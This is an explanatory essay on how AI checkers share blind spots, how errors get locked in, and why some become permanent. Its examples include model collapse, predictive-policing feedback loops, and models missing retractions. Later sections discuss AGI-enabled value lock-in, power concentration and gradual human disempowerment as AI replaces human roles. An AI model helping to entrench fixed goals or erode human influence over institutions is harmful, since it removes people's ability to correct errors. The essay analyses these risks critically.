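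The two studies also combined their models differently. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system flagged it. When a panel's scores decide whether to accept a paper, the other models' scores can outweigh the score of the one that flagged an error. An editor who wants to find errors should therefore read the combined list of criticisms instead of averaging the scores. This takes time, since the 11 configurations produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates or false alarms.

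Models with very different scores don't necessarily complement each other. In Hamroun's test, the best model found more than three times as many planted flaws as the weakest, but the scores don't show whether the weakest found any that the best one missed. To find out, an editor has to compare the lists of flaws each model found.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farm plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

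In a simplified example with invented numbers, two firms each want to hire one person from a large pool that contains a single outstanding applicant. Each firm has its own recruiter, who would independently rank her first 60 per cent of the time. An algorithm would rank her first 80 per cent of the time. A recruiter or algorithm that fails to recognise her ranks her far down the list. If the firms rely on their own recruiters, one of them hires her 84 per cent of the time, because both recruiters overlook her only 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and one of them hires her only 80 per cent of the time.

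Neither firm has a reason to switch back to its own recruiter. When both use the algorithm and chance decides which firm hires first, each has a 40 per cent chance of getting her. A firm that switched back would have a 36 per cent chance.

The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in another model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

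Critics also worry that when employers share an algorithm, an applicant it wrongly rejects will have nowhere else to apply. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. But accurate recruiters would also agree on which applicants are unsuitable, so the 20 per cent includes correct rejections as well as shared mistakes.

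The effect of a shared checker depends on who gets another try. The author of a flawed paper can send it to a second journal after the first rejects it. If the two journals' checkers each miss 30 per cent of flawed papers independently, 51 per cent of such papers will get past one or the other. If both journals use the same checker and it always gives the same answer for a given paper, only 30 per cent will. But if that checker wrongly rejects a sound paper, the paper will fail at both journals. A wrongly refused claimant is in the same position if the office hearing the appeal uses the software that produced the refusal.

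### The same few models at every step

If authors, reviewers, reporters and officials all use models from a few suppliers, each check adds less than its test score suggests. Suppose a journal's checker finds 70 per cent of the errors in unchecked drafts. If authors have already run a similar checker on their papers, and the correlation between the errors the two checkers catch is 0.5, the journal's checker finds only 35 per cent of the errors that remain. Most of its reports will list no errors, and the editor may conclude that the papers are sound. A reporter who then asks a chatbot whether one of the papers is reliable may be running much the same check a third time.

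Shared blind spots are a bigger problem when one model checks another's writing. If a benefits office uses an LLM to draft its reasons for a decision and a related LLM to review them, the reviewer may accept a mistake for the same reason the drafter made it.

Human reviewers may be losing some of their independence too. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviewers' criticisms of the same paper overlap more than they used to, even among reviews that a detector doesn't flag as AI-written. Some of those reviewers may still have used AI, so the study can't show how much of the increase comes from AI.

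AI-written reviews can also become training material for later AI reviewers. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), models trained on a larger share of AI-written reviews gave more papers ratings of 5 or 6, especially papers the conference's own reviewers had rated lower. A conference using such a model would find it harder to identify its weakest submissions.

### Choosing different models

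Buying checkers from different companies may reduce shared blind spots less than expected. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared how pairs of models, drawn from 15 that anyone can download, judged whether claims were true. It used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

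The formula at the start of this section explains the small gain. If two checkers each miss 30 per cent of errors, lowering the correlation between their misses from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of errors that both miss from 16.6 to 14.5 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each checker's miss rate to 25 per cent would reduce that share to 13 per cent. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, depending on the pair and the dataset. A journal would do better to test pairs on errors it already knows about than to choose them by brand.

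Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. The method can't detect when both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one. On three datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the statements that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, but the method could prove only 2 to 11 per cent false.

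Mueller tested six remedies for AI review panels, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses they had missed and discouraging them from conforming. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Having the models write their reviews separately prevents them from copying one another, but it can't remove mistakes they would all make on their own.

### Tests, proofs and people

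An institution can directly measure which errors its checkers all miss by planting errors for them to find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses 45 altered papers and 15 unaltered ones from each collection, so it can count false alarms as well as misses. Three LLMs from different companies vote on whether a review found each planted error. These LLMs may share blind spots too, but they are told what the error is and only have to check whether the review describes it. When a reviewer flags a number in an unaltered paper, an LLM turns the objection into a calculation, and ordinary code runs it.

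A test with planted errors covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought of. Because the test included deleted passages, Litvak discovered that every system missed certain omissions. If it had included only false sentences, the pooled systems would have caught every planted error.

Rule-based programs complement LLMs because they fail for different reasons. GRIM rejects an impossible mean however convincing the surrounding paragraph is, and Lean rejects an invalid proof step even if every LLM rates it as plausible. Both have narrow uses, and an LLM can reintroduce the blind spot by mistranslating a theorem into Lean, especially if a similar model then checks the translation.

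For everything else, an institution can have people examine a random sample of the work that its AI checkers passed. If 2 per cent of the papers passed contain a major error and the reviewers find every such error in their sample, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one. If the reviewers find only a third of major errors, as in the trials of human peer review, they need a sample of about 450 for the same chance. These reviewers have to work without AI, which is hard to enforce, as ICML found with its own reviewers.

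An institution can also appoint an adversarial reviewer, whose job is to argue that a paper or decision is wrong. An LLM told to do this will raise more objections, but it will still miss flaws it can't recognise. A human opponent may have information that the other checkers lack. A rival laboratory may have tried the experiment and failed, and a newspaper's source knows what he said. In the Robodebt example, the waiter knew which fortnights had brought in no wages. Models could not have worked that out from the annual total, however many of them rechecked it.

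## How errors can become permanent

An error that every checker misses may still be found years later, when someone looks again with a better tool or new information. Lock-in occurs when an error or arrangement persists because the means of revising it have weakened or disappeared, so looking again no longer helps.

An error is locked in if nobody can receive, judge or act on a report of it, even when the evidence is good. An error can be corrected slowly without being locked in. *Scientific Reports* took more than three years to retract its paper on Tall el-Hammam, but critics could publish their objections and the editors could act on them. Lock-in also differs from path dependence, in which an early choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt but doesn't rule them out. For example, people keep typing on QWERTY keyboards because they learned on them, but anyone can still buy another kind.

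Some writers define lock-in by duration instead. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions, quotes one under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. That definition would include harmless cases, such as a correct theorem that mathematicians can recheck whenever they like.

Lock-in is a matter of degree. If an institution has a 5 per cent chance of fixing an error each year, the error has a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the error has a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long.

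### Retracted papers in AI answers

Retracting a paper doesn't change the models already trained on it. Mike Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* tested three downloadable models on 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Each model classified between 82 and 88 per cent of the papers as not retracted. The models' answers often noted that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so the models were probably relying on the text in the prompt rather than on their training. For 125 of the papers, all three models missed the retraction.

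In an earlier test that Thelwall also worked on, ChatGPT assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*.

A chatbot with web access can check whether a paper has been retracted, but in mid-2025 many failed to do so. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools marketed specifically for research never got all five right. When asked for an overview of a subject, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases. The scoring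 was strict, since an answer that called a paper "controversial" counted as wrong. Newer or paid tools may do better.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI systems on how well they avoid relying on retracted papers. The score is one minus the share of citations supporting a system's claims that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers without a warning, would score 0.95. Retracted papers are rare, so almost any system will score well on ordinary questions. The score is more informative on subjects with many retractions, such as stem cells, where one study found that three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted papers in their answers.

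These errors need not be permanent, because public databases list retractions and a program can check those lists before it uses a paper. A downloaded model will keep what it learned for as long as anyone runs it, but its owner can add such a check.

A nonsense phrase is harder to remove because no database lists it. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the term "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s. Software that digitised them had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later the phrase appeared in two Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

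Snoswell and colleagues gave models fragments of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The likely source is Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training. Filtering out every page that contains the phrase would also remove the pages explaining that it is a mistake.

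People were also slow to act. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper whose senior author was one of the publisher's editors, Elsevier said it was "content" with the phrase. It later corrected one paper that used the phrase.

The phrase may be less durable than Snoswell and colleagues suggest when they call it a "digital fossil" that is almost impossible to remove. Screening software now looks for it, and future models will also learn from articles that explain the mistake. A plausible mistake, such as a wrong dose that several papers have copied, would be more dangerous because nobody would think to search for it.

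### Decisions that create their own evidence

Some errors persist because acting on them produces evidence in their favour. Suppose a police force has one patrol and sends it each day to whichever of two areas has more recorded crime. By chance, area A starts with slightly more recorded crime, although area B has slightly more actual crime.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a crime on a visit | 10% | 11% |
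| Records at the start | 12 | 10 |
| Visits over 1,000 days | 1,000 | 0 |
| Records at the end | about 112 | 10 |

In the records, A now appears to have 11 times as much crime as B. Collecting more data this way will only make the mistake look better supported.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a gentler rule, under which each area's chance of a visit equals its share of the records. If both areas have the same crime rate and start with one record each, area A's eventual share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of the areas ends up with more than 90 per cent. If the crime rates are 10 and 11 per cent, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate.

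This can take a very long time. If areas A and B start with ten records each, B has about 20,000 on average by the time A has 10,000, and B still gets only two thirds of the patrols. A rule that always sends patrols to the area with more records does its damage much sooner.

Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the patrol went. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that reports can't remove the distortion entirely, but their formula implies that it can become small. If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in the other area, A should get 47.6 per cent of patrols. A gets 46.4 per cent if residents' reports count as much as the patrol's discoveries, and 37.6 per cent if reports have a tenth of the total weight. This assumes that people in both areas are equally willing to call the police.

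Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the problem directly by giving a crime less weight if the patrol was likely to be there anyway. Their evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real police forces.

A benefits office that investigates only the claimants a model selects has the same problem, since it never learns about errors among the others. It can avoid this by also investigating a small random sample of claimants. The error becomes permanent only if the office can't draw such a sample or nobody there is willing to act on the result.

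### Models trained on model output

AI developers may create a similar loop when they train new models on text that older models wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the problem with a die that someone rolls ten times to estimate how often each number comes up. There is about a 16 per cent chance that no roll gives a 2. If that happens, the estimate for 2 is zero, and new rolls simulated from the estimate will never give a 2.

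Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that something similar can happen to language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. Perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points over the generations. When they kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

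Later studies seem to contradict one another. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models don't collapse if developers keep the human text and add AI-written text to it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that collapse generally persists in a mixture of the two unless the share of AI-written text shrinks towards zero.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the disagreement. It found eight definitions of collapse across 28 papers. Under one, errors grow without limit over successive generations of models, and keeping the old data prevents this. Under another, extra training data helps less than it would if all of it were real, which can happen even when the old data are kept. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly assume that developers throw away all earlier data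 with each generation, which they don't do. They still consider the loss of rare material a real threat.

Events so far support them. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74 per cent of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or altered, yet models have continued to improve.

Losing rare material can make errors harder to correct, because an objection to a popular finding may appear on three web pages while the finding appears on thousands. If a model loses the objection, a student who asks it about the finding won't hear of the objection. Searching the web only partly solves this, since *RAG Collapse* reports that a model's answers also become less varied when it looks up documents it wrote itself. Archives help keep errors correctable, because developers can return to older human text as long as somebody keeps dated copies.

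### People and models that reinforce each other

A false belief could also become fixed if people learn it from a model and the model learns it back from them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a group in which everyone repeatedly measures the same quantity, with some random error. Each person tells an AI what they believe, the AI combines the answers and reports the result, and people then adjust their beliefs. They treat the report as independent evidence although it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice.

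The outcome depends on how much weight the AI gives each person (*λ*₁), how much weight each person gives the AI (*λ*₂), and the number of people (*N* − 1, where *N* includes the AI). After one trip from the people to the AI and back, confidence in a belief has been multiplied by:

(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the product of all three numbers is 0.64, so the echo fades, new measurements dominate, and the group reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44, so the echo grows faster than the evidence and the early measurements determine what everyone believes.

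How easy the threshold is to cross depends on how the AI combines people's answers. If it averages them, each of the 100 people has a weight of 0.01, and the product is *λ*₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group. They also prove only that the group never settles on exactly the right value. The final belief may still be very close to it if the early measurements were good.

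Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano, along with an authority that read everyone's opinions and summarised them. After 200 rounds on each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, opinions had converged near one extreme or the other. The simulated people were told to consult the authority and update their views, and they received no new evidence, so the setup almost guaranteed some convergence.

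Finally, they examined 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's own messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could study. In a separate analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

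These data don't establish lock-in. Three updates is a small sample, and other things may have changed around the same time. People may also have brought a narrower range of questions to ChatGPT because they had learned what it was good at. Even if their opinions had become more alike, they might have been converging on the truth. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their own users. These trials should also test whether people still change their minds when they see contrary evidence.

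### When people stop adding knowledge

Good advice from AI could make errors harder to correct too, if people stop learning things that others need to know. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about the patient. Studying a case teaches the doctor about both, and other doctors can then use the general knowledge. If an AI gives good advice about each patient, doctors make better decisions but have less reason to study, so the general knowledge that everyone relies on may shrink.

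In the model, general knowledge (*X*) grows with what people learn (*a*) and becomes outdated as the world changes (*d*):

1 / next period's *X* = 1 / (*X* + *a*) + *d*

Suppose *d* is 0.1 and people add 5 units each period. Knowledge stays at 5. If AI advice leads them to add only 1 unit, knowledge falls and levels off at about 2.7. It disappears only if people keep reducing their effort. They do this under some conditions in the model, because studying a case is less useful when there is little general knowledge to apply to it.

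Those conditions are strict. The model makes the cost of effort proportional to effort raised to a power. Once knowledge is very low, it continues down to zero only if that power is below 1.25, which means that doubling effort multiplies its cost by less than about 2.4. Economists often assume a power of 2, so that doubling effort quadruples its cost, and then even a little knowledge starts to grow back. The model therefore produces a lasting decline more easily than a complete collapse.

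The main version of the model also assumes that AI creates no general knowledge, which is already untrue in mathematics. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though people may still contribute too little. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who could pass on what they know.

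There is some evidence of the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT covers well. But many questions on such sites repeat old ones, so the loss of new knowledge may be smaller than the drop in questions.

The MIT Stone Center's summary of the model's policy implications describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. That would mean giving patients worse advice today to protect knowledge that might otherwise decline. The model also supports a less drastic policy, better sharing of what people learn, which always improves welfare in the model. For example, a hospital could publish its unusual cases and a benefits office its appeal decisions.

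*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that when a single global AI system combines shared knowledge in place of specialised local ones, learning gets worse on at least one subject. It also found that a system can do harm by updating too quickly on what people currently believe.

### Could an institution preserve its goals forever?

Institutions have always changed partly because staff die, records decay and successors disagree with founders. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of change. They claim that an institution without them is possible and might last for millions of years or more, but they don't claim that anyone will build one.

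A digital record can last indefinitely if someone keeps several copies and repairs any copy that differs from the majority. If each of three copies has a 1 per cent chance of damage to a given digit between checks, most copies will have that digit wrong 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure is about 0.001 per cent.

The next premise is that AGI could apply the stored goals to new situations. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means and treating their answer as final. The institution could keep the original AI systems, consult them about hard cases and replace any later system that had drifted from them.

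The last premise is that the institution could defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to resist outside threats. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that better forecasting would help people in power avoid mistakes that might lead to their removal. It also suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners might keep them indefinitely.

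The premise about storage is the safest. The premise about AGI is much less certain, because an AI may not keep its goals separate from its knowledge. People's values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and they change with experience. If AI systems are similar, one that learns enough to understand a new situation may also change its goals, while an unchanged copy of the original may not understand the situation at all. Comparing many copies would catch random drift but not a mistake made at the beginning, because identical copies would all share it.

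The premise about defence requires an extraordinary concentration of power. If several rivals remained, an institution that refused to adapt could lose to one that adapted. Governments would also have to agree on what to preserve, and many have good reasons to stay free to change course.

Such an institution, if it existed, would detect and reverse every departure from its goals, but it could not correct the goals themselves. Argyris and Schön call the first kind of correction single-loop learning and the second double-loop learning.

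In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for one set of values persisting for an extremely long time. He argues that this would be bad even if the people who chose the values meant well. Past societies accepted slavery, and today's moral views probably also contain serious errors that nobody has recognised. A society that fixed its values now would keep those errors. MacAskill therefore favours a period in which people leave the major questions open and explore different moral views.

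One objection is that some values deserve to be permanent, such as the rejection of slavery. MacAskill also recognises a paradox in his proposal, since a society that wants to keep its options open has to entrench some rules, such as free speech, to stop people from closing off those options. But unlike most entrenched rules, a rule that protects criticism leaves people free to argue against it.

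His historical cases show that values can last a long time but eventually change. China's Han dynasty made Confucianism its official philosophy, and it remained influential for about two thousand years. Scholars reinterpreted it many times, and it lost its official status in the twentieth century. To lock in values permanently, AI would have to prevent both reinterpretation and the loss of official status.

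### Institutions that no longer need people

Institutions could also stop correcting errors without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate if it treats them badly enough. As AI takes over this work, people lose some of their ability to make institutions respond to them.

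Competition encourages organisations to replace people with AI, even if every organisation would prefer that none did. A company that keeps expensive staff may lose business to one that doesn't. People might look to the state for protection, but a state has less reason to protect them if it gets most of its revenue from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent and catastrophic loss of human influence, even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile AI system.

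Errors would go uncorrected more often because institutions would be less likely to act on complaints. A benefits office might still have an appeals form and an AI that replies politely, but nobody whose job or budget depended on getting the answer right.

Kulveit and colleagues move too quickly from economic need to political influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments take great care not to offend them because they vote. Norway gets large revenues from oil and remains a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that voting rights developed in societies that needed most of their citizens, and that oil has helped rulers elsewhere to ignore the public. Nobody knows whether voting would still give people influence if governments needed almost no one's labour.

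*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Unemployed voters might demand limits on AI, or an economic crisis might cut off investment in it. Such a reaction would be a form of correction, but it has to come while people can still enforce it, and a gradual change gives them no obvious deadline.

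Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data on how much influence people still have. An agency could contribute by recording the share of complaints that change a decision or a rule. If that share fell year after year while errors stayed as common, the agency would be getting worse at correcting its errors, even though every procedure was still in place.

### Cheaper second looks

AI can also help correct errors that have persisted only because looking for them was too expensive. San Francisco found hundreds of old reporting duties in its laws, and Scancar and colleagues screened 25 years of cancer papers in one study. Litvak paid 30 cents a paper for the best AI reviewer, and at that price an institution could check a million old papers for $300,000. Judging whether the flagged errors are real would cost far more, but the institution could again revise an archive that nobody had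 reread for decades.

Some researchers want to speed up the tools that help most with this. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that the order in which AI abilities arrive matters. They recommend bringing forward tools for reasoning, such as forecasting and fact-checking, and tools for coordination, such as those that help countries negotiate or check that others are keeping an agreement. Funders could pay for the data and software these tools need instead of waiting for companies to find them profitable.

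If forecasting and coordination tools arrived early enough, people could use them to notice a dangerous concentration of power and agree on a response. But a government could also use the forecasts to anticipate opposition, and a small group could use the coordination tools to stay united against everyone else. Forethought's argument about prediction implies that better forecasts would help whoever is already in power stay there.

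Funders could reduce this risk by giving priority to courts, auditors, journalists and opposition parties, who have a reason to look for the government's mistakes. These groups would also need access to records and the power to make someone respond. The Australian tribunal had already identified the error in Robodebt, so a better tool for finding it would not have made the department stop.
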